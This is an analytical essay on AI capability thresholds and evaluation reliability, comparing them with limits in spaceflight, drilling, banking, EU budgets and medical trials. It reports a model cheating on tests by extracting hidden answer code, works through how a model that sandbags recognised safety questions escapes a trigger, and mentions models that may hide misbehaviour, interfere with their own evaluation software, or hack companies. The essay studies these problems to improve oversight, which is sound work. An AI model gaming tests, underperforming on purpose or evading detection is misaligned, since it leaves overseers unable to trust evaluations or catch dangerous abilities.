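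OpenAI's record suggests that a threshold does more to make a company prepare safeguards when the company knows how to build them. OpenAI prepared its biological safeguards before it classified ChatGPT agent as High, and it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each release since February 2026. But its framework had called for a Critical standard since April 2025, and when Astra's results came in nearly 16 months later, the company still had to work out what that standard should contain. This fits Karnofsky's view that the best goals are ambitious but achievable. It is also worrying, because the most dangerous abilities are likely to need the safeguards that are hardest to build.

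Some effects of a threshold leave no trace. A product manager who knows that a model would need safeguards the company doesn't have may never propose releasing it, or may plan a weaker version from the start. A company can also quietly delay a model without giving a specific reason. Even serious incidents can take months to become public. KTVU reports that Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

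Dates are better evidence than a count because they can show whether a company began work before it had to. According to the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI has begun to prepare for a model that is Critical in biology and is developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards. If it publishes a standard before it has such a model, the threshold will have prompted the preparation that was missing for Astra.

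## Whether tests can show which side of a threshold a model is on

Anthropic and OpenAI made several of their decisions without knowing whether the model had reached the threshold. Even a developer with a perfectly placed threshold would need a test that separates models above it from models below it. Chance, the tester's choices and the model's own behaviour can all cause a test to put a model on the wrong side.

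### What a safety margin buys

Suppose a model is dangerous if it can answer at least half of all questions of a certain kind. A developer tests a model with 100 of these questions, drawn at random, and acts if it gets 50 or more right. A safe model that can answer 45 per cent of all such questions will still reach 50 about 18 per cent of the time, and a dangerous one that can answer 55 per cent will fall short about 13 per cent of the time. The developer can add a safety margin by acting at 40 instead, or ask more questions.

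| Test | Safe model triggers action | Dangerous model escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, trigger at 50 | 18% | 13% |
| 100 questions, trigger at 40 | 87% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 questions, trigger at 500 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With the margin, the developer will almost certainly catch the dangerous model, but will also restrict most models that are nearly as able and still safe. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a miss could be catastrophic and a false alarm only adds some unnecessary filters. Asking more questions reduces both kinds of error, which is practical for a quiz but not for an experiment in which each "question" is a person spending weeks in a laboratory.

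A score just under the threshold is also weak evidence of safety. A score of 49 is only one and a half times as likely from the safe model as from the dangerous one, while a score of 40 is 55 times as likely. Anthropic was therefore right to be uneasy when the measured uplift from Claude Opus 4 was just under Anthropic's limit.

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard programming problems, just below the threshold of 22.5. Anthropic averaged ten attempts, which removes most of the luck in how the model does on each problem. But a different set of 45 equally hard problems could easily have moved the average by one or two problems, enough to change the result.

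Anthropic also builds in another kind of margin by testing several versions of a model during training and counting the best score that any of them achieves. If the safe model in the example took five fresh tests of 100 questions, it would reach 50 at least once almost two thirds of the time. The dangerous model would hardly ever score below 50 on all five.

### One model, several scores

More questions help only if everyone agrees on how to run and mark the test. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon (the length of task a model completes half the time) of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR marked such attempts.

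| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. If time horizons doubled every three and a half months, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about 16 months. The standard method sensibly gives no credit for a stolen answer, since stealing it doesn't show that the model can do the task. But the model might still be able to do it, and leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

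METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and relied instead on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research. METR's estimates can be imprecise in less extreme cases too. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

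The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, though it does not test for dangerous abilities. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on how much it reasoned before each move. Astra would have been above a threshold of 50 per cent at three of the six reasoning settings with the standard harness, and at all six with the other.

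OpenAI had raised the issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored just 7.8 per cent in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that standard conditions make comparisons between companies fair. That is a good reason to use a common harness for ranking models, but for a safety threshold the higher score is the relevant one, because an attacker would use whatever harness worked best. In Astra's case the higher score also cost less to obtain, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

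Differences in testing conditions can also make experiments with people hard to interpret. Anthropic asked experts with doctorates to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and counted the errors serious enough to make it fail. Those using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 such errors out of a possible 18, compared with 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four, so the extra errors may be due to the shorter time rather than a less helpful model.

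Anthropic also changed the cut-off for this trial. It had treated an average below 4.5 errors as an important warning, but lowered the figure to 1.8, which it said better represented the difficulty of turning a complex protocol into physical work. Users of Opus 4.6 averaged more errors than either figure, so the change did not affect the ruling on that model. A later model whose users averaged three errors would have triggered the old warning but would not trigger the new one.

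### When models outgrow the test

A test gives useful information only while models get some of it right and some of it wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that, earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. By September, Astra had nearly perfect scores with one harness. A test is saturated once the best models score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. Safety tests tend to saturate before models become dangerous because most are easier than the harmful task people are worried about. Each harder replacement also takes longer to build and run.

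Anthropic's threshold for AI research was at the time the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work, and it ran out of useful tests for this. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 had "just barely reached" the scores below which it could easily have ruled the ability out. It therefore also asked 18 employees who used the model heavily, and none thought the model could do an entry-level researcher's job.

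Opus 4.6 went well past some of the same limits. In one test, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster, when the cut-off was 300. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out the threshold, and based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether three months of improvements to the model's tools could make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven employees said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the five who hadn't answered "unlikely" and changed its official count to none out of 16, reporting that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

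METR criticised this survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so if all 16 employees had thought there was a 40 per cent chance, the result would have been a unanimous no. Anthropic wrote in the questionnaire that it would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". It followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and one of the five never directly answered the question. METR suggested neutral wording, more participants, and an option for a chance below 1 per cent.

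METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had largely automated any dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use comes too late to inform a release decision. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing researchers, so even an accurate survey showing that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher could have missed a large acceleration.

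Anthropic judged its next models largely by comparing them with its existing ones. In May 2026, its *System Card* for Opus 4.8 reported that the model did not surpass the company's most capable model. In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as Claude Mythos 5 and "not close to substituting for" its research staff. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts the comparison but complains that the autonomy tests are "fully saturated and they're going on vibes".

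Comparing a new model with an older one is quick, but if the ruling on the older model was wrong, each comparison repeats the mistake. Small improvements can also add up unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledged this "frog-boiling effect" when it discussed a set of creative biology questions. Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent on them, and biologists with doctorates had scored 14 per cent on a subset, but Anthropic did not know what score should count as passing.

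### Measuring the pace of progress

Anthropic's newer AI research threshold depends on the pace of progress, which the Epoch Capabilities Index can still track when any one of its tests saturates. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic looks for an acceleration by splitting the history of its scores on the index at a particular model, fitting a straight line to each part, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 suggests that progress has sped up.

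The result depends on where the split falls. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and the models score 100, 108, 116, 124 and 140.

| Split at the model that scored | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 16 | 20.8 | 1.3 |
| 116 | 16 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 124 | 16 | 32 | 2.0 |

If the threshold is a doubling, only the last split shows that the company has reached it, and that result depends on a single new model. Anthropic had to interpret a similar jump in 2026, when it placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its earlier trend. Opus 4.7, released later, was only about 1 point above that trend. It did not affect the calculation because it was less capable than Mythos, so the evidence of acceleration still came from one model. Outsiders can't easily repeat the calculation, since most of the tests in Anthropic's version of the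 index are internal.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

Quizzes and surveys are substitutes for watching people use a model to do the dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the public experiment that comes closest to this for biological weapons. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that mimic producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

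The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI models (6.6 per cent). Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI models and 19 per cent without, and so few people succeeded that the trial gave little information about the difference between the groups. At the internet group's observed success rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

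To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks after the trial. They estimated that access to AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Whether that answers the question depends on the threshold:

- If the threshold were a doubling of success, the trial could not show which side the models were on, because the interval includes both no benefit and a doubling.
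- If it were 2.8 times or five times, the figures Anthropic used when it tested Opus 4, the models would be below it. But Anthropic chose those figures for written plans, and they may not suit laboratory work.
- If it were "meaningful help to novices", as in OpenAI's framework, the models might well be above it. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, although it did not finish more often.

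A larger trial could settle the first case. By the standard sample-size formula, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would require a little over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part. The trial would still measure what ordinary novices achieve, and a determined attacker may achieve more. In the existing trial, participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with model access never uploaded an image for analysis. The researchers warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

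Such a trial also describes models that developers have replaced by the time it is published. This one ended in August 2025 and came out in February 2026, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. Its more lasting result is that the models did very well on written biology questions but gave novices modest help at the bench. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. A high score on a written test is therefore weak evidence that a model has crossed a threshold for practical help, though a low score may still be good evidence that it has not.

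### Abilities that a test fails to bring out

Even a low score shows that a model is below a threshold only if the testers brought out the model's full ability. Opus 4.6 made code run 427 times faster with an experimental set of tools, more than twice the speedup it achieved with the standard set. Anthropic took this as a sign that existing tools, more than the model itself, might be holding performance back. If a threshold depends on what a model can do with the best tools, an unchanged model may therefore cross it months after release.

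Testers have to search for the combination of settings that gives the best score, because turning every setting up doesn't always produce it. On a test of using software tools, Opus 4.6 scored 62.7 per cent at high effort and 59.5 per cent at maximum effort. Testers have to stop searching at some point, without knowing how much higher a score they could have found.

Tests would also mislead if a model recognised them and deliberately did badly. Suppose the dangerous model in the first example, which can answer 55 per cent of questions, recognises a fifth of them as part of a safety test and gets those wrong on purpose. Its rate falls to 44 per cent, and its chance of scoring below a trigger of 50 rises from 13 to about 87 per cent. With the trigger at 40, it would still score below it about 18 per cent of the time. Asking 1,000 questions would make the problem worse, because the developer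 would measure the lowered rate more precisely and the model would almost always score below a trigger of 500.

METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about its test environment. METR did not report how often this happened. The cheating it described raised the model's scores. METR found such open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR might be more worried if later models appear to behave much better, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. It thinks outsiders could distinguish better behaviour from hidden misbehaviour only with deep access to a company's internal systems, which the usual pre-release tests don't provide.

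Anthropic's employees relied heavily on Opus 4.6 to find faults in the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results, often under time pressure. The company thought the risk of interference was low for this model, but warned that teams might start accepting changes to their tests that they did not fully understand.

### Fixing the procedure as well as the score

Supporters of thresholds can accept these difficulties and reply that developers have specified too little in advance. A score of 50 per cent means little unless the developer has also specified the number of questions, the harness, the effort spent on elicitation and the treatment of cheating. Anterola and colleagues similarly argue that thresholds shared between companies need a common measurement procedure as well as a common minimum. Auditors could then compare results, and a developer could not choose the most convenient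 way of testing after seeing the scores.

Fixing the procedure in advance would have prevented several of the problems with Anthropic's tests. Every group in the virology trial would have had the same number of days. Before the survey, Anthropic would have stated which respondents it would contact afterwards and how it would count their revised answers.

A procedure can still fail when a model does something its designers did not expect. METR's existing rule for cheating gave a clear answer of 11.3 hours, but METR distrusted it because the model had cheated so much. The developer therefore also needs to decide in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. For example, it could promise to treat a model as over the threshold if reasonable ways of scoring the test put the model on different sides.

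Precautionary activation looks like such a default, but OpenAI did not apply it consistently to Astra. Anthropic handled doubt about Opus 4.6 in three different ways. It kept the safeguards it had first applied to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the lower weapons threshold. It decided that the model had not crossed the higher weapons threshold, though it was less sure of this than it wanted to be. It also decided that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold, but still wrote the sabotage report that crossing it would have required.

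The sabotage report is the best example of a default that worked. Anthropic had promised it in advance to avoid "making difficult calls about edge cases". Anthropic only had to compare Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, which is much easier than deciding whether a model could replace a researcher. But this default was practical because a report is much less of a burden than a halt.

### Paying for doubt that does not end

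A default of caution works well if better tests will soon settle the question. But once a test is saturated, later models are unlikely to score low enough to remove the doubt, so the developer has to keep the safeguards for every new model. This has largely happened with the lower weapons threshold. Anthropic has treated its leading models since Opus 4, including Opus 5, as able to help make known weapons. The threshold no longer helps the company distinguish between these models, and has become a standing requirement for safeguards.

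Whether that is worthwhile depends on the safeguard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers can never bring their estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous below 10 per cent, and that a dangerous model without safeguards would do 100 units of harm a year. The expected harm is then 10 units a year. Filters that cost 2 units a year and prevent half the harm are worth keeping indefinitely, because they prevent 5. A halt that costs 60 units a year isn't justified, because it would prevent only 10. If a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm a year, the expected harm would be 100 and the same halt would be justified. People who agree about how uncertain the tests are can therefore disagree about halting if they disagree about how bad the worst outcome would be.

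A developer could limit the harm from a false alarm by deciding, when it activates safeguards, what evidence would allow it to remove them. For the laboratory trial, this might mean paying for 300 people in each group and removing the safeguards only if the upper end of the interval were below a doubling. The exemption would have to be limited to models no more capable than those in the trial. More capable models would need a new trial, and if each trial took as long as the first, the safeguards on the newest model would stay in place for most of its commercial life.

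## How fixed limits have fared under pressure in other fields

AI developers have used evaluation thresholds only since 2023, and few of those thresholds have yet conflicted with something a company badly wanted to do. Engineers, bank regulators, finance ministers and medical researchers have worked with fixed limits for much longer, often with strong reasons to relax them.

### A temperature limit on the eve of a launch

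On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning unless the rubber seals in the rockets' joints were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the engineers chose 53°F because it was the seal temperature on the coldest earlier flight; they had not calculated the temperature at which the seals would fail. That flight had the worst leak of hot gas past a seal, so the limit was arguably too lenient.

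Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, disputed the engineers' reasoning. By his own later account, he also complained that Thiokol was trying to "generate a new Launch Commit Criteria on the eve of launch". NASA had flown 24 times under the existing criteria, and with a limit of 53 degrees it might have to wait until April. People are likely to object in this way when they first hear of a limit just as it is about to block their plans. But the 24 successes were weaker evidence than they seemed. If each launch had a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, NASA would still have had a 29 per cent chance of completing 24 without one, and none of those launches had been as cold as this one would be.

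After conferring for about thirty minutes, Thiokol's managers recommended launching. Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, had presented the original advice against launching. He testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had tried to prove that the motor would not work, and could not. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that this standard was unreasonable. Five of the seals held even on the fatal flight, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

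NASA did have a written temperature limit, but it applied to the solid fuel, which had to average at least 40°F. Mulloy noted that the fuel was at 55°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, called this reading of the rule "asinine", because such a large mass of fuel would cool by only a few degrees in several hours of extreme cold. The fuel temperature therefore could not show whether the seals were too cold. The next morning a crew checking the launch pad for ice measured about 25°F on the surface of the left booster and 8°F near the bottom of the right one. The joint that later failed was between the right booster's two lower segments. The crew did not report the readings because there was no launch criterion for surface temperature.

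The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that NASA would not have launched below 53 degrees if that figure had been among its criteria. This supports setting limits early, but it was easy to say after the accident. The night before the launch, the weather where ships would recover the boosters was outside another written limit, and NASA went ahead because that limit was only advisory.

### A formal stop with a standing exception

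NASA had also placed a formal hold on shuttle launches six months earlier. In June 1985, engineers found that one seal in a nozzle joint had never sealed and that hot gas had begun to erode its backup. The first seal had lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the 0.090 inches they had calculated as the maximum. The Presidential Commission recounts that Mulloy and a review committee responded by placing a "launch constraint" on all later flights. Mulloy then waived it for every one of them, including six in a row before Challenger's.

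Mulloy and the contractor, Thiokol, disagreed about what a constraint required. Mulloy thought he had to present the latest damage at the review before each flight and argue that it was within past experience. A Thiokol engineer thought no launch could proceed until everyone agreed the problem was under control. The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, not the type of joint whose failure destroyed Challenger, but if Mulloy had enforced it strictly, the shuttle would not have flown that January.

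The officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan began her research because she suspected misconduct, but ended by stressing how closely NASA followed its own procedures. In this case NASA broke its rules, which required managers to report launch constraints to the level above.

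### A test that nobody had agreed how to fail

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, tested whether the cement at the bottom of BP's Macondo well was keeping out oil and gas. They used a negative pressure test, in which the crew lets the pressure in the well fall to zero, closes the well and watches the gauge. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero, which is a clearer dividing line than any AI evaluation has.

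The *Chief Counsel's Report* to the national commission on the spill records that the pressure climbed back to 773 pounds per square inch on one attempt and reached 1,400 on the next, about what an expert would expect if there were no cement at all. BP's witnesses said the drilling crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid higher up pressed on a rubber seal and passed the pressure down into the well. The crew members most closely involved died in the blowout and could not give their own account. Every industry expert the investigators consulted said there is no such effect.

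One of BP's two supervisors had the crew repeat the test through a second pipe that led to the same space. The second pipe showed no pressure or flow for half an hour, while the first still read 1,400. The two pressures should have matched, so something was wrong, possibly a blockage in the second pipe. The supervisor kept returning to the 1,400 reading, for so long that the crew found it funny, but the group eventually accepted the second pipe's reading and passed the test. The test would have failed under a rule that counts conflicting results as a failure, and an AI developer could adopt the same rule for ambiguous evaluations.

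Neither BP nor Transocean, which owned the rig, had a standard procedure for running or interpreting the test. The Hill's *Gulf spill investigators wonder why rig workers didn’t raise alarm over test* reports that there were no industry or federal guidelines either. Nobody had calculated in advance how much water should come out of the well when the crew released the pressure. On one attempt 15 barrels came out, when three to five would have been normal. BP did not require its supervisors to consult engineers on shore before moving on, and there is no evidence that they did.

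The investigators concluded that the people on the rig had assumed the cement was sound and kept proposing explanations until they convinced themselves. Their own lives depended on the answer, so a strong personal interest in safety is not enough to prevent this kind of reasoning. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) makes a simpler criticism, that work went ahead even though repeated tests had failed to demonstrate that the cement was sound. By that standard, the crew should have stopped even if the readings had been ambiguous. US regulators later required the test on certain offshore wells and adopted a standard for testing cement before it counts as a barrier.

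### Bank limits that regulators enforced too late

A numerical legal limit leaves much less room for improvised explanations. US bank regulators have had such limits since 1991, when the audit office of Congress, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), criticised how they handled weak banks. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 cases of banks that struggled to meet minimum standards for capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks. In about half the cases, their efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. GAO judged that 37 of the cases warranted stronger action, and found that banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers.

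GAO recommended a "tripwire system" that would force regulators to respond to specific unsafe practices. Congress adopted tripwires but tied the main ones to capital. Regulators must impose tighter restrictions as a bank's capital falls through set levels, and they must generally take the bank over within 90 days if its capital falls to 2 per cent of its assets. GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007) explains that Congress wanted to correct the weak oversight during the 1980s banking crisis and also told regulators to write safety standards that did not depend on capital.

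The financial crisis that began in 2007 tested the system. By mid-2011 more than 300 banks had failed, costing the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). The Federal Reserve's inspector general concluded that regulators had applied the capital triggers appropriately (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011). But GAO found that the triggers did little to save troubled banks or limit the cost of their failure, because capital lags other signs of a bank's health, as American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels* reports.

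For example, suppose a bank has $100 million of assets and $8 million of capital. Borrowers will never repay $10 million of its loans, but it has so far written off only $2 million of that. Its reported capital is therefore $6 million, about 6 per cent of its assets and three times the level at which regulators must take it over. Its true capital is minus $2 million. By the time its reported capital falls to 2 per cent of assets, the bank will have been insolvent for a while, and regulators can only decide how to close it.

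The inspector general also blamed the sudden and severe recession, and nobody knows how much the failures would have cost without the triggers. Bankers had their own reason to welcome GAO's criticism, because they had long complained that regulators cared too much about capital. Still, the remedy is fairly clear. Kupiec (2016), in *Fixing prompt corrective action*, recommends a ratio based on nonperforming assets, such as loans that borrowers have stopped repaying, as an early warning. In the invented example, this ratio could reveal the trouble before the bank admitted its losses. It would also raise some false alarms, because some of those borrowers would start paying again.

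### The improvised 3 per cent

The EU's limit on government deficits has affected behaviour despite having no scientific basis. Under this limit, a government's yearly deficit should not exceed 3 per cent of the country's economic output. The figure goes back to 1981, when the French president, François Mitterrand, told his finance ministry to find a simple rule for keeping public finances stable. The deficit was then about 2.6 per cent. Two experts, Guy Abeille and Roland de Villepin, thought a limit of 2 per cent would be politically too harsh, so they proposed 3. France had set its limit just above its current deficit, much as an AI developer whose model scores 54 might choose a threshold of 55. A decade later, the negotiators of the Maastricht treaty adopted the same number for the whole EU.

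By 2003 five members, including Germany and France, were running deficits above the limit. The finance ministers who had to judge them were also their colleagues and might one day need similar leniency. That November the ministers declined to take the next step towards sanctions against Germany and France. As of 2021, the EU's procedure for excessive deficits had never led to a sanction.

Yet the limit changed how governments behaved. In *Bunching at 3 Percent*, Caselli and Wingender (2018) compared actual deficits with an estimate of how they would have been distributed without the rule. They found that 20 per cent more yearly budgets than expected had deficits close to the 3 per cent limit. Large deficits became rarer, but so did surpluses.

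The limit therefore worked partly as a target. It seems to have restrained the governments that would have borrowed most, while some that would have borrowed less moved towards it. Rasmussen similarly expected people under pressure to use up a safety margin. A common threshold for AI could improve the least careful developers' behaviour but make the most careful ones less cautious. The clustering may exaggerate the change in actual borrowing, because a government close to the limit has a reason to adjust its accounts.

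The procedure also seems to have influenced governments without fining them. By one estimate, eurozone governments under formal scrutiny while drafting their budgets cut their deficits by an average of 0.46 per cent of output, about 15 per cent of the limit. Research on fiscal rules more generally finds that strict rules reduce deficits more than lax ones. So a limit without a credible penalty can have a moderate effect if someone regularly checks compliance, but large states will still break it when they have strong enough reasons.

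### Heart trials before and after registration

Medical researchers, like AI developers, can be tempted to decide what counts as success after seeing the results. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to help on any one measure. If researchers try 20 independent measures, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will show a benefit, and they can present that one as the purpose of the trial. Registration is meant to prevent this by requiring them to name their main outcome in a public register beforehand.

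*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered ahead of publication, but all 25 of the later ones had.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
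|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, 12 to 14 of the trials (48 to 56 per cent) could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate. The exact number depends on how many of the trials that succeeded on their main outcome are also among the 12.

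Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. They found that the share of trials using placebos had barely changed, which counts against the explanation that later trials more often compared new drugs with effective treatments, making a benefit harder to show. They could not rule out other explanations, including that ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving less for a new drug to add, and that the institute had become more closely involved in running the trials. They also count a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, even if the researchers may already have had data. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000.

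Other registered trials have succeeded much more often. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases be Improved?* examined 83 registered trials with published results and found that 30 of the 55 with industry funding met their main objective, compared with 7 of the other 28. These figures are not directly comparable with the 8 per cent rate, because this study also counted a treatment as successful if it was no worse than the alternative. But they make it unlikely that registration alone reduces the success rate that far.

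Registration doesn't guarantee that researchers keep to their plans either. People who have compared published papers with the register have found that researchers dropped, added or swapped main outcomes without saying so, even in leading journals. Sometimes the register contains no results to compare. According to *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, researchers posted results for 36 per cent of the trials from 2007, the year the register opened its results database, and for no more than a quarter of those from any earlier year. The register still helps, because a reader who suspects that researchers changed their main outcome can look up the original. Before registration, there was often no record to check.

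### Why some limits held better than others

Whether people respected a limit had little to do with how it was chosen and more to do with who could make an exception and who would find out. The EU's 3 per cent deficit limit was a political improvisation, and the usual cut-off for statistical significance in drug trials is a convention. Both influenced behaviour more than the pressure test at Macondo, whose limit was based on physics.

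| Limit | Who could relax it | Did outsiders see the exceptions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal temperature of 53°F | Managers at Thiokol, under pressure from NASA | No | Thiokol withdrew it the same evening |
| Shuttle launch constraint | The manager responsible for the boosters | No | He waived it for every flight |
| Zero pressure at Macondo | The crew and BP's supervisors on the rig | No | They explained the reading away |
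| US bank capital | Congress | Largely | Regulators applied it, but too late to help much |
| EU deficits | The member governments together | Yes | Large states broke it, but large deficits became rarer |
| Main outcome of a trial | The researchers, but with a public record | Yes, if they checked | Reported benefits fell sharply, perhaps partly for other reasons |

In the two accidents, the people who wanted to go ahead also decided whether the limit applied. AI developers do the same when they decide whether a limit applies to their own models. The EU's experience suggests that giving the decision to outsiders is not enough if they expect to need the same leniency themselves. An industry body made up of AI developers might be lenient for that reason.

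Small penalties can also be more effective than large ones, because people are more willing to impose them. EU ministers were very reluctant to fine Germany, but medical journals lost little by rejecting unregistered trials, and many major journals began doing so in the early 2000s. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a limit on who can use a model instead of a halt.

Banks had an outside enforcer and clear numbers, but their capital limit responded too slowly. Most capability evaluations give earlier warning because developers run them before release. Thresholds for AI research are slow in the same way as the bank limit. Anthropic's and OpenAI's both require a sustained acceleration, so much of the change would already have happened by the time anyone could confirm it. The share of research tasks that models complete without help might show the change earlier, but it would be less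 certain to matter.

Exceptions do less damage to a limit when everyone can see them. In 2020, EU countries openly invoked an escape clause to borrow during the pandemic, and other governments, lenders and voters knew the borrowing rule was not in force. Mulloy's waivers left the shuttle rule formally in place, so his superiors had no reason to ask why the shuttle was still flying.

These cases cannot show how often limits hold. Investigators studied Challenger and Macondo because they ended in disaster. If a NASA manager ever delayed a launch because of a contractor's last-minute limit, there would have been no accident and no commission to investigate the decision.

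### What AI lacks

The other fields had many cases to learn from. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions before the Challenger disaster, hundreds of banks failed in four years, and EU governments report their deficits every year. People can use these cases to estimate how often something fails and whether changing a rule helps. No AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind that capability thresholds are meant to prevent, so nobody can check whether models above a threshold cause more disasters than models below it.

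Mistakes in AI thresholds are also harder to discover than mistakes in bank triggers. When a bank trigger comes too late, the deposit insurance fund loses money, and the government can raise the trigger. If an AI threshold is too high, the first clear sign may be a catastrophe. Nobody finds out whether a model would have been safe if the threshold is too low and the developer halts. Releases without incident give some reassurance about ordinary misuse, but very little about an event that might happen once in a thousand releases.

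The limits in other fields also applied to more stable measures. Accountants can disagree about the size of a deficit or a bank's capital, but they work from common rules, and a deficit of 3 per cent means much the same from one year to the next. Governments could therefore write the 3 per cent limit into a treaty. It would make little sense to do the same with a score on an AI evaluation, because the score may be out of date within months.

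Evidence from other fields about how people behave applies to AI better than evidence about where to set a threshold. Lund described trying to prove that a rocket would fail, and an engineer at an AI company could face the same demand for proof the night before a release. That comparison does not depend on the failure rate of the rocket's seals. The pressure may be stronger at an AI company, because NASA had no rival about to launch its own shuttle. But an AI company can copy a model and test it thousands of times under different conditions before release, an advantage that neither NASA nor the crew at Macondo had, so it has less excuse for settling a disagreement about the evidence in a half-hour meeting.
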